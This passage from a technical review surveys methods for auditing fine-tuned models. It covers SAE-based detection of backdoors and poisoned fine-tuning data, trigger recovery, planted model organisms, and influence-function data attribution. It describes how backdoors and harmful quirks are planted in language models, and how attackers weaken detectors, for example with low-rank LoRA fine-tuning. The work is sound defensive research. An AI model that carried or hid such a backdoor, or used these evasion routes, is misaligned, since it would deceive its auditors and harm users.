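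Claude read the text that activated each of these 169 features and flagged 12% of them as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample of features. One of the features was active where the model noted that it had seen the tag. Strengthening this feature made the model repeat the phrase even when the tag was absent.

The team then repeated the search on the poisoned data with an ordinary model that had never learned the backdoor. Claude flagged 17% of the features, more than before. Poisoned text can therefore produce suspicious features even when the model has learned nothing from it. Strengthening these features never produced the behaviour, so this test distinguished real findings from false ones. Bricken and colleagues describe their method as sensitive but not specific. It also needs the fine-tuning data, which an auditor could search directly. The crosscoder they compared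 it with also found backdoor features, but did not separate them from many unrelated changes.

### What a base-model dictionary misses

Auditors often use a base-model SAE because one is available free of charge. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, measured how well such an SAE describes the effect of fine-tuning. The experiment used Gemma-2-9B and ordinary, harmless instruction data. Prasanth K passed the differences through Google's public SAEs for the base model and computed the relative error:

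$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lVert \Delta h - \widehat{\Delta h} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert}$$

An SAE that always returned zero would have an error of 1. The base-model SAEs had errors between 1.13 and 2.46, so they were worse than always returning zero. SAEs trained on the differences had errors between 0.34 and 0.65 on new prompts.

Part of this gap may come from applying the public SAEs to differences between activations, which are a very different sort of vector from the whole activations they were trained on. Prasanth K also reports that the new features point in directions unlike any in the old dictionary, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.07. But the best match for any given vector among 16,384 random directions in a space of that size would also have a cosine of about 0.07. The result could therefore mean that fine-tuning created new concepts, or that many of the new SAE's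 features never moved far from their random starting points.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and applied a base-model SAE to the whole activation from each checkpoint, as the SAE's makers intended. The raw activations hardly changed direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.96. The SAE's feature strengths changed much more, with similarities as low as 0.56 in a late layer. A base-model SAE can therefore be used to detect that fine-tuning changed something, but it is less reliable for identifying what changed, because some of the features that changed had nothing to do with the task.

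An auditor can reasonably use a base-model SAE as an alarm. To describe what changed, a difference SAE is the better choice.

### CANARY

CANARY is an alarm of this kind, and it has produced the most striking result in favour of looking inside the model. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, computes a score for each prompt *x*:

$$S(x) = \left\lVert \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{mask}(\mathrm{Enc}(\Delta h(x)))\big) \right\rVert^2$$

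Enc and Dec are the encoder and decoder of a base-model SAE. The mask sets to zero the features that mainly reflect style and formatting. The score is the squared length of the masked reconstruction, so a reconstruction of (0, 1.2, 1.6) has a score of 4. The auditor averages the score over 10 to 30 prompts from the relevant field and compares the result with the average for a fine-tuned model known to be clean. The method doesn't require the model to generate text or anyone to label prompts.

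For the main experiment, Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on medical advice, of which between 1% and 20% was harmful. For comparison, Parekh used an output test that exaggerates the difference between the two checkpoints' word probabilities and then counts harmful answers to 30 prompts. The gap in the table is the difference between the average scores of contaminated and clean models, in standard deviations.

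| Harmful share of the data | AUROC of CANARY | Gap | Harmful answers in the output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.000 | 3.28 | No signal |
| 2% | 1.000 | 3.41 | No signal |
| 5% | 1.000 | 3.47 | No signal |
| 7.5% | 1.000 | 3.31 | 13.3% |
| 10% | 1.000 | 2.99 | 13.3% |
| 15% | 1.000 | 3.59 | 26.7% |
| 20% | 1.000 | 3.67 | 26.7% |

CANARY perfectly separated contaminated models from clean ones at 1% contamination, while the output test detected no contamination below 7.5%. When Parekh replaced the harmful advice with a harmless legal persona or random tokens, the AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance, so the score was not simply responding to any fine-tuning.

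The output test was a weak baseline, though. Finding no harmful answers to 30 prompts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of nearly 10%. Parekh also describes an experiment on a model with 5% contamination, in which suppressing 16 features cut the rate of harmful answers from 70% to 10%. The output test had found no harmful answers at that level of contamination. The prompts were presumably different, but if so, better prompts would have revealed the problem without an SAE.

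A second comparison was much closer. Here the task was to sort individual prompts, and CANARY's AUROC was 0.96. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions also scored 0.96. It measures how far the probabilities *p* of the next word *v* have moved:

$$D = \sum_v p_{\text{tuned}}(v) \log \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

An auditor can compute KL divergence from the models' output probabilities, without access to activations. Parekh reports no KL result for whole checkpoints, so KL might detect 1% contamination just as well as the SAE. Parekh argues that an auditor cannot tell from a single number which features are responsible, but can use the SAE to find and suppress them. This is an advantage for repairing a model, but it does not show that detection needs an SAE. The SAE did outperform measuring the length of Δ*h*, which scored 0.88.

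The size of the gap is also puzzling because it barely changes as contamination rises from 1% to 20%. Parekh nevertheless derives a detection limit of about 0.3% from a formula in which the score rises in proportion to contamination. The score may reach its ceiling below 1%, or it may reflect some other difference between the harmful and clean runs. Either way, the table gives little support for extrapolating below 1%.

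According to the abstract, the 1% result holds for four architectures, but the paper shows it only for the half-billion-parameter model. At 5% contamination, detection AUROC was 0.95 or more for three of the four architectures. It was about 0.82 for the fourth, SmolLM2-1.7B, because that model's scores varied widely even after clean fine-tuning. The four models have at most about two billion parameters, and all the harmful data came from one field.

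CANARY requires a trusted base model and a clean fine-tuned model for comparison. A company checking a supplier's model may have the first, since the base is often a public release. To get the second, it has to fine-tune a model on similar data it already knows is clean. CANARY raises an alarm when a score is two standard deviations above the clean average. Parekh gets a false positive rate of under 2.5% by assuming that clean scores follow a bell curve, so an auditor should check that rate on real clean models.

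Parekh also tried to evade the detector. Rewriting the harmful advice in calm clinical language made no difference, and adding noise to the training updates lowered the AUROC only to between 0.95 and 0.98. Fine-tuning with rank-4 LoRA lowered it to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh calls this self-defeating for an attacker, because such a small correction can carry less harm. That seems optimistic, since a rank-2 correction was enough to pass on a strong preference for wolves in experiments by Nief and colleagues. Because LoRA is so common, a developer could also weaken the detector by accident.

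### When there is a trigger

CANARY needs no trigger because the contaminated models had none. They gave bad advice when asked medical questions, and Parekh tested them with such questions. Studies of real backdoors usually begin with information that an auditor would lack. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) and *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) use prompts that contain the trigger. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues began with the backdoor's behaviour and tried to work out the trigger.

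| Study | What the researchers used | What the method finds |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | The poisoned fine-tuning data | Suspicious features |
| Kumar | Labels for triggered prompts | A backdoor feature |
| Parekh | The field of the harmful data and a clean fine-tuned model | Contaminated checkpoints |
| Zeng and colleagues | The trigger and the attacker's target answer | Backdoor features |
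| Mahmoud and colleagues | The trigger of a different backdoor | Triggered prompts |
| Qin and colleagues | The backdoor's behaviour | The trigger |

Zeng and colleagues measured how much of a backdoor is visible without its trigger. They ran clean and poisoned models on prompts with and without the trigger, which gives four combinations. For each one they computed the margin *g*, the model's preference for the attacker's answer over the right one. They then split the total shift into three parts:

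- The trigger effect is the change in *g* when the trigger is added to a clean model's prompt.
- The weight effect is the change in *g* when a poisoned model replaces the clean one on an ordinary prompt.
- The interaction is whatever remains when both are present:

$$I = (g_{\text{poisoned, trigger}} - g_{\text{poisoned, plain}}) - (g_{\text{clean, trigger}} - g_{\text{clean, plain}})$$

With a short phrase as the trigger, the total shift was 18.7. The trigger alone contributed 0.5, the change in weights alone contributed almost nothing, and the interaction between them contributed 18.2. Across three kinds of trigger, the interaction made up at least 86.6% of the shift. Comparing these checkpoints on ordinary prompts would therefore reveal at most about a tenth of the backdoor's effect on the answer.

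Those were dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger to an example and gives it a wrong label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label, so every label is correct. This poison is harder to notice in the data but may be easier to find in the model. On a news-sorting task, Zeng and colleagues looked at the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor. Even without the trigger, 1 to 9 of these features were stronger in the poisoned model in the dirty-label attacks, compared with 8 to 18 in the clean-label attacks. The difference was smaller on film reviews, with 1 to 3 features in the dirty-label attacks and 3 to 5 in the clean-label attacks. Zeng and colleagues needed the trigger to find these features, and it is an open question whether an auditor could find them without it.

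Their method for disabling a backdoor doesn't require the defender to know the trigger. It finds the features whose average strength on incoming prompts differs most from their average on clean ones, and holds them at normal values. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, this cut the backdoors' success rates from 61–100% to at most 15.4%. But the method works only if enough of the incoming prompts contain the trigger to move the average. If one prompt in 10,000 has it, the average will hardly change.

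Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether different backdoors use the same features by planting several in Qwen3-8B. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it refuse harmless ones, and another made it give dangerous advice to people in a particular country. For each of three backdoors, they ran triggered prompts through the clean and poisoned models and listed the ten features that changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists.

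Those five features also affected backdoors that the team had not used to select them. Suppressing one feature cut by 96% the success rate of a backdoor that made the model misjudge sentiment, and suppressing another removed the refusal backdoor completely. The overlap was weaker for a backdoor that the team inserted by editing the weights directly.

If different backdoors shared features, an auditor could plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model and use its features to look for unknown ones. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of one backdoor and applied it to the others. Its AUROC for telling triggered prompts from clean ones was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. The classifier flags individual prompts rather than poisoned checkpoints, so it can't help an auditor who has no triggered prompts. It would be more useful for monitoring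 a deployed model, since an attacker has to send the trigger at some point. But triggered prompts would be so rare in ordinary traffic that, at an AUROC of 0.8, nearly all the alarms would be false.

### Working backwards to the trigger

An auditor may be able to guess what a backdoor does without knowing what triggers it. For example, a company might worry that its coding model sometimes writes insecure code on purpose. Qin and colleagues looked for the trigger in such cases, considering only concepts, such as "the prompt mentions fruit", and not arbitrary strings.

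Their simplest method starts with harmless prompts and the suspected response. It computes the average gradient of the loss on that response, which shows how the activation would have to change to make the response more likely. It then scores each feature in an SAE by taking the dot product of the feature's direction and this gradient. Features with large scores are candidates for the trigger. A more elaborate method searches for a small set of features that produces the response when added to the activation.

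They tested these methods on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed response to a particular topic, and recovered all three triggers. One model gave its response only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and the more elaborate method found both concepts in one step. For a blind test, Hua built another of the models and told Qin only its fixed response. The search produced a short list of features, including one for astrological signs. Qin wrote prompts combining these candidates and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

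The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given a warning about bananas, the methods found features for food safety and gluten but none for peanuts. The team also tried the unmodified Llama model with the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. The simpler method ranked a feature related to Mars among its top ten at only one of the three layers tested, along with features for killing and clothing.

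The toy models were easy to audit because their responses were fixed sentences that usually hinted at the trigger, and because the team had fine-tuned only the later layers so that an SAE of an earlier layer would still apply. Qin and colleagues treat their success as weak evidence that the problem is solvable, and they have stopped working on it. The outlook is worse for poisoned images, because a trigger such as a green square in the corner is arbitrary, and they left out arbitrary triggers.

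### How researchers plant the content

Researchers test these methods on models with planted content, usually made by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined whether this makes the content unrealistically easy to find. They planted three harmless quirks (false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts) across 61 models, using seven ways of planting each quirk. They adjusted the training so that nearly all the models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any large difference in how easily a method found the quirk would then come from how the team had planted it.

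One of the methods, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases on average. The team then trained 96 more models, the students, on the answers of teacher models that already had or imitated a quirk, using a different base model each time. When the teacher had learned its quirk through training, the oracle identified the quirk in the student only 16.3% of the time, although the students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers.

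For most methods, quirks were also among the hardest to find when Szablewski and colleagues introduced them during the model's original training. They used OLMo 2, whose developers publish all its training data, and altered some of the examples in a late stage that teaches the model which of two answers people prefer. They expect quirks planted even earlier to be harder still to find. If they are right, the experiments on fine-tuned models overstate how well these methods would detect poisoned data in a pretraining scrape.

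There was no simple way to predict which models would be hard to audit. Diluting the quirk examples with an equal amount of unrelated text lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods varied by quirk and sometimes by base model. Shuffling the data had little effect. Having the original model for comparison generally helped when a method found anything. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of its main results.

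This weakens the case for CANARY and difference SAEs as general tools, because Parekh and Kumar each relied on one kind of planted content. Their results might hold under other training methods, but an auditor shouldn't assume that they do.

Attackers can also hide backdoors deliberately. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) show that some backdoors are provably hard to detect from a model's weights under standard assumptions. Their result is for image classifiers whose weights an attacker has edited directly.

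## Tracing a behaviour back to training examples with influence functions

An auditor who has found a suspicious behaviour in a model can use data attribution to look for the training examples that produced it. The best-studied tool for this is the influence function, which estimates how the model would behave if a given example had been absent from its training data. Statisticians devised influence functions in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

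Suppose an image generator draws a résumé with a real woman's name on it, and the auditor suspects it came from a particular scan in the training data. The direct test is to delete the scan, retrain the model, and measure how much worse the new model is at producing that picture. This is very expensive even for one scan, and ranking every image in CommonPool this way would take 12.8 billion training runs. Influence functions estimate the result of each run without retraining the model.

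### From retraining to a formula

Let θ stand for the model's weights, *L* for the loss and *z′* for the output under investigation. A low loss on *z′* means that the model readily produces it. The trick is to treat deletion as the end point of a gradual change. Give one training example *z* a little extra weight ε, and let training find the best weights under that change:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \big[\, R(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) \,\big]$$

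Here *R* is the average loss over all *n* training examples. Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary model. Each of the *n* examples has weight 1/*n* in the average, so setting ε = −1/*n* removes *z*.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, whatever the value of ε. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

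*H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. The chain rule turns this shift in the weights into a shift in the loss on *z′*, and multiplying by −1/*n* gives the estimated effect of deletion:

$$L(z',\theta_{\text{without } z}) - L(z',\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z',\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

A positive score means the model would be worse at producing *z′* without *z*, so *z* supported the behaviour, and a negative score means the opposite. The factor 1/*n* is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

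The Hessian can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has only two weights, the test gradient is (1, 1), and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 10 and 1.

| Training example | Gradient | Score ignoring curvature | Gradient divided by curvature | Score with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 |

Example A scores 3 and B scores 2 when curvature is ignored, but accounting for it lowers A's score to 0.3 and leaves B's at 2, so B ranks higher. The loss curves ten times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, which means the rest of the data constrain the first weight tightly and removing A would barely change it. They constrain the second weight only loosely, so removing B would change it a good deal.

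### Approximating the curvature

Even a small language model has around 100 million weights, so its Hessian would have 10 million billion entries, making it too large to store, let alone invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three common workarounds. All three first compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, using random projections that roughly preserve dot products.

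- GradSim (gradient similarity) ignores curvature, like the third column of the table above.
- TrackStar estimates curvature from the compressed gradients themselves. It finds the directions in which gradients are often large and gives them less weight.
- K-FAC handles each layer separately and splits its curvature into two smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two tables of a million entries replace one of a trillion.

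Sindlinger and colleagues also scale every gradient to length one, so that a few examples with huge gradients don't fill the top of every list. With this scaling, A and B in the two-weight model would each score 0.71 under GradSim, while under the version with curvature A would score 0.30 and B 0.95.

Software has made attribution calculations feasible for very large models. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters using four graphics processors, although each benchmark run scored only 512 training texts.

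### Where the derivation breaks down

The formula requires training to have reached a minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that modern networks usually stop at weights that are neither optimal nor stationary. In some directions the loss is flat or curves downwards, so the formula is undefined. If the second number in the example's Hessian were 0 instead of 1, calculating the score for B would require dividing by zero.

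The usual fix is to replace *H* with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix that has no negative curvature, and to add a constant λ, called damping, to its diagonal. The choice of λ can decide the ranking. In the two-weight example, A scores 0.27 and B scores 1 when λ = 1, but A ranks first again for any λ above 17.

The repair also changes what influence functions estimate. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the damped version estimates the effect of starting from the finished model and raising or lowering the loss on one example, while penalising any change in the model's other outputs or in its weights. This is called the proximal Bregman response function, and it differs from the effect of retraining without the example. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used the same repair when it applied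 the method to large language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that the original form performs poorly in practice. Some newer work, such as *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), checks its estimates against this target instead of against retraining. A method can do well on such a check and still be wrong about how the model would have turned out without the woman's résumé.

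Randomness is another difficulty. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. A difference between a model trained with the résumé and one trained without it may therefore be due to chance. To account for this, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define influence as a change in the distribution of models that training might produce. In a toy problem, they found a data point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between retrained models. A score based on averages would have missed this effect. Somewhat reassuringly, they also derive influence functions for long training runs without requiring the loss to have a single minimum.

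Then there are groups. Auditors often want to know the effect of a whole set of examples, and the standard practice is to add up the individual scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, explain why this goes wrong for near-duplicates. Once the model has trained on one copy, adding a second does little, so the sum overstates the benefit of adding both. In the other direction, it understates the damage from removing both. Heo and colleagues add a term for the interactions. If *u* is the sum of the examples' curvature-corrected gradients and *f* is the behaviour being measured, the estimate for removing a group *S* is

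$$\hat{I}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^\top u + \frac{1}{2n^2}\,u^\top H_f\, u$$

Suppose that removing either of two identical scans would move one weight by 0.1, and that *f* has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 10 at the weight's current value. Removing one scan changes *f* by 0.1 + ½ × 10 × 0.01 = 0.15. Removing both changes it by 0.2 + ½ × 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, twice the 0.2 that the usual sum predicts from the slope alone. On six combinations of datasets and small models, the corrected estimate tracked the effects of real retraining substantially better than the plain sum did. Duplicates are common in web data, as Hong and colleagues found with their résumés, so an auditor should score all the copies of a document together.

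### A controlled test of the top-ranked examples

Influence functions could still be useful in practice. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the training examples these functions rank highest contain the relevant content. Earlier studies of pretraining data had not isolated that content and checked whether the model learned the behaviour from it.

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical rule or a fact, and separate the training sentences that have it from those that don't.
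2. Train one model on all the sentences and another only on those without the property.
3. Test both models on sentences that differ only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Keep the cases that the full model gets right and the other model gets wrong, since the full model probably learned those from the removed sentences.
4. Rank a pool of about five million training sentences by how much more they influence the correct sentence than the incorrect one. Count how many of the top ten have the property.

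The models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For facts, the property was a link between two entities, such as Paris and France. The team removed every sentence that mentioned both entities and, for the less common entities, sentences that mentioned only one.

The baseline was BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It needs no access to the model. The table shows results for the largest models.

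| Property | Correct example | Share of the top ten with the property, best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words such as "anymore" | "I'm not playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | About 30% | 100% |
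| Facts, general text | | At most 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | | At most 26% | Lower |

In aggregate, the scores favoured sentences with the property for most combinations of property, method and model size. K-FAC was the most consistent method, though TrackStar was slightly better on facts. GradSim was the weakest.

The results for facts are the most worrying for an auditor. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities in the fact, and only 19% mentioned both. Some named neither entity and shared only a phrase such as "capital of". About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team blames the fragments on scaling gradients to length one, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

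These are not necessarily mistakes. A model may learn about reflexives partly from sentences like "the boy hurt his knee", and about Paris from the many sentences that don't mention France. Removing the sentences about the Wikipedia facts lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model evidently learned many of the correct answers elsewhere or guessed them. The experiment measured whether a highly ranked sentence has the property, not whether it influenced the model.

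A high influence score is a good reason for an auditor to open a training file, but it does not prove that the file contains the suspected content. If the ten images with the highest scores for the generated résumé are two résumés and eight invoices, the scores are no evidence that the invoices contain personal details from résumés. The model might have learned about layout from the invoices.

The test was also easier for influence functions than most audits would be, because ranking by contrast requires a matched incorrect example, which an auditor may not have. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked about as well for "there", questions and facts, but not for reflexives or "anymore". On the other hand, the models were small and the team trained each only once. Evidence from larger models is not much more encouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and co-authors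 on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. They also cite Kowal and co-authors, whose Concept Influence method replaces the loss on an output with a measure of the concept itself.

### When keyword search wins

BM25 did badly on facts because of how this test was set up. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" cancels the word "Paris", which leaves a search for "France". Ranking by the correct sentence alone improved BM25's results substantially.

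It did very well in an experiment by Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on books from Project Gutenberg, and had each model write sentences. They used each attribution method to rank the training texts by their influence on a sentence, then trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked texts and measured how much the sentence's probability changed.

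| Texts used | Random choice | TrackStar | BM25 | The team's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, top 1 | 1.6% | 3.9% | 159.1% | 133.8% |
| Wikipedia, top 10 | 8.8% | 8.9% | 57.0% | 77.7% |
| Gutenberg, top 10 | 50.0% | 56.2% | 103.0% | 355.1% |

TrackStar did barely better than chance here, though the team tested it without the part of its curvature correction that depends on the query. Their own method makes two copies of the model, trains one to make the generated sentence more likely and the other to make it less likely, and ranks training texts by how much the two copies differ on them.

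The test favours near-copies, because an extra training step on a text that resembles the sentence will change the sentence's probability whether or not the model learned the sentence from that text. Berdoz and colleagues therefore also retrained the book model without the top 20, 50 or 100 texts for a handful of sentences. The loss rose most when they removed the texts their own method had chosen, which supports their ranking, although on very few cases.

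It makes sense for an auditor to run the keyword search first, because it takes little compute and may find the source of a fact or name straight away. It is less useful for tracing style, since the output and its source may share few words.

### Disagreement between methods

Different attribution methods will probably give an auditor different lists of training examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. The methods drew on four sources of information: gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, and shared words. Rankings agreed moderately between methods of the same type and poorly between types. This pattern depended on the task but was stable across models.

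Methods of different types can still do equally well on a practical task. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that they often agree on which of two documents matters more, even though their full rankings differ. That may be enough for choosing training data, but an auditor who has to name the ten images behind an output needs the top of the ranking to be right. Agreement between an embedding method and a gradient method is stronger evidence than agreement between two gradient methods, which can share errors.

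Another family of methods avoids the assumption of a minimum by following the training run step by step. If example *z* was in the batch at step *s* and training ended at step *T*, the estimated effect of leaving it out of that one step is

$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(z',\theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and the product in brackets carries the effect of the omission through every later step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared such estimates with the results of actual retraining. They found that existing methods assume plain gradient descent, whereas developers nearly always use AdamW, an optimiser whose updates also depend on past gradients. The table shows the rank correlation with retraining (1 would be perfect) before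 and after they corrected for this.

| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Corrected for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped in every case, but large errors remained at high learning rates. The errors also grew with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. Pretraining is long, so the estimates are likely to be worst for examples from its early stages. The method also needs a record of the training run, including intermediate weights and the order of the data, which outside auditors rarely have.

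### Deleting or rewriting the influential examples

If the influence scores are accurate, deleting the top examples should weaken the behaviour and repeating them should strengthen it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, using four open language models with one to seven billion parameters. The behaviour was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 such questions, selected 2.5% of the data, and retrained from the same starting model with the data in the same order.

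Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction. Stronger reweighting didn't help. Rewriting the answers worked much better. Replacing the answers to the selected questions with refusals made the models abstain more, and replacing them with confident answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were clearly larger than those of rewriting random examples. The same contrast appeared for refusing unsafe requests.

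Influence functions are supposed to predict the effect of deleting training examples, so this failure is direct evidence against reading the scores as causes. The success of rewriting shows only that the method finds examples closely related to the behaviour. Rewriting also adds lessons that were not in the original data. A developer who deletes the top-ranked examples after an audit should therefore test the retrained model and not assume that the problem has gone.

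Abstention is a broad habit that a model can learn from many different examples, and the remaining 97.5% of the data may have been enough for it to do so. Deleting examples might have a larger effect on one particular output, such as a picture.

### Image generators

Attribution methods are relatively easy to test on diffusion models. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) relies on seed consistency, which means that two models trained separately on the same images turn the same starting noise into nearly the same picture. A researcher can generate a picture, remove the training images that a method ranks as most influential for it, retrain, and generate again from the same noise. If the removed images mattered, the picture should change more than it would after removing the same number at random.

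The baseline is similarity search, the same embedding search used in an ordinary data audit, with the generated picture as the query. It doesn't use the model under audit. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) compared it with attribution on a model trained on about 100,000 captioned photographs from the MS-COCO collection. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the top 500, 1,000 or 4,000 images and retrained the model from scratch. The table shows how much the loss on the picture rose, in thousandths.

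| Method | Time per picture | 500 images removed | 4,000 images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.01 seconds | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| DINO similarity | 0.01 seconds | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| D-TRAK (gradients) | 47 seconds | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| AbU+ (unlearning) | 2.3 hours | 5.8 | 10.7 |
| Wang and colleagues' fast method | 0.02 seconds | 5.3 | 9.4 |

DINO, like CLIP, is a general-purpose image encoder. AbU+ makes the model unlearn the generated picture, then checks which training images the model has become worse at reconstructing. The fast method adjusts ready-made embeddings until a similarity search reproduces the AbU+ ranking.

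Once we subtract the effect of random removal, plain DINO similarity search achieved 54% of the AbU+ effect for 500 images and 63% for 4,000, in less than a hundred-thousandth of the time. Attribution with AbU+ still found something that similarity search missed.

Liu, Serrà and colleagues ran a similar test on three datasets in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026). For each picture, they removed the top 2% of images all at once and retrained the model. The figures are AUROCs for distinguishing the effect of each method's removals from the effect of random removals, averaged over four measures of image similarity.

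| Method | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ArtBench-10 (artworks) | MS-COCO (captioned photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| DINO similarity | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| DAS (gradients) | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| MUCS (unlearning) | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| TID (gradients, K-FAC) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| TIDE (activations) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The team developed TID and TIDE. TID estimates how much the model's denoising of the picture would change without a given training image. TIDE is a small network trained to reproduce TID's rankings from the generator's activations, which it does in milliseconds. DAS, from *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024), had already outperformed older gradient methods in removal tests on smaller datasets.

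On CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10, similarity search was far behind. On MS-COCO, the most similar of the three datasets to a web scrape, DINO search matched DAS and came within 0.05 of the best method. When Liu and colleagues used only CLIP similarity to measure the change in the pictures, DINO search was slightly ahead of TID, at 0.81 to 0.79, but the difference is within the margin of error. *GUDA* (2026), which attributes pictures to groups of training images, likewise found CLIP similarity competitive for ranking the groups but typically weaker at identifying the top group.

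These experiments removed hundreds or thousands of images at a time, so they don't show that any method can detect the effect of a single résumé. Their datasets were also tiny by web standards. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) did search all of LAION-400M for the sources of Stable Diffusion pictures, using CLIP embeddings tuned for attribution, but nobody knows their true sources.

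Wang and colleagues also applied their method to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Retraining it repeatedly was too expensive, so they tested only whether the fast method could predict the AbU+ ranking. Even AbU+ was too slow to run on the whole dataset, so for each generated picture they ranked only the 100,000 LAION-400M images nearest to it by CLIP similarity. An influential image that looks nothing like the output could therefore not appear in the results. Some of the candidates may not have been in the training data at all, since the developers trained Stable Diffusion on subsets of LAION-5B. The test shows that the fast method can approximate AbU+ at this scale, but neither study removed images from LAION and retrained the model to check whether the AbU+ rankings were correct.

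Liu and colleagues warn that attribution scores alone do not establish copying. A high score for the woman's résumé would be a reason to compare the scan with the generated picture. A close match in the details would be much stronger evidence of copying than the score.

### Attribution needs the training data

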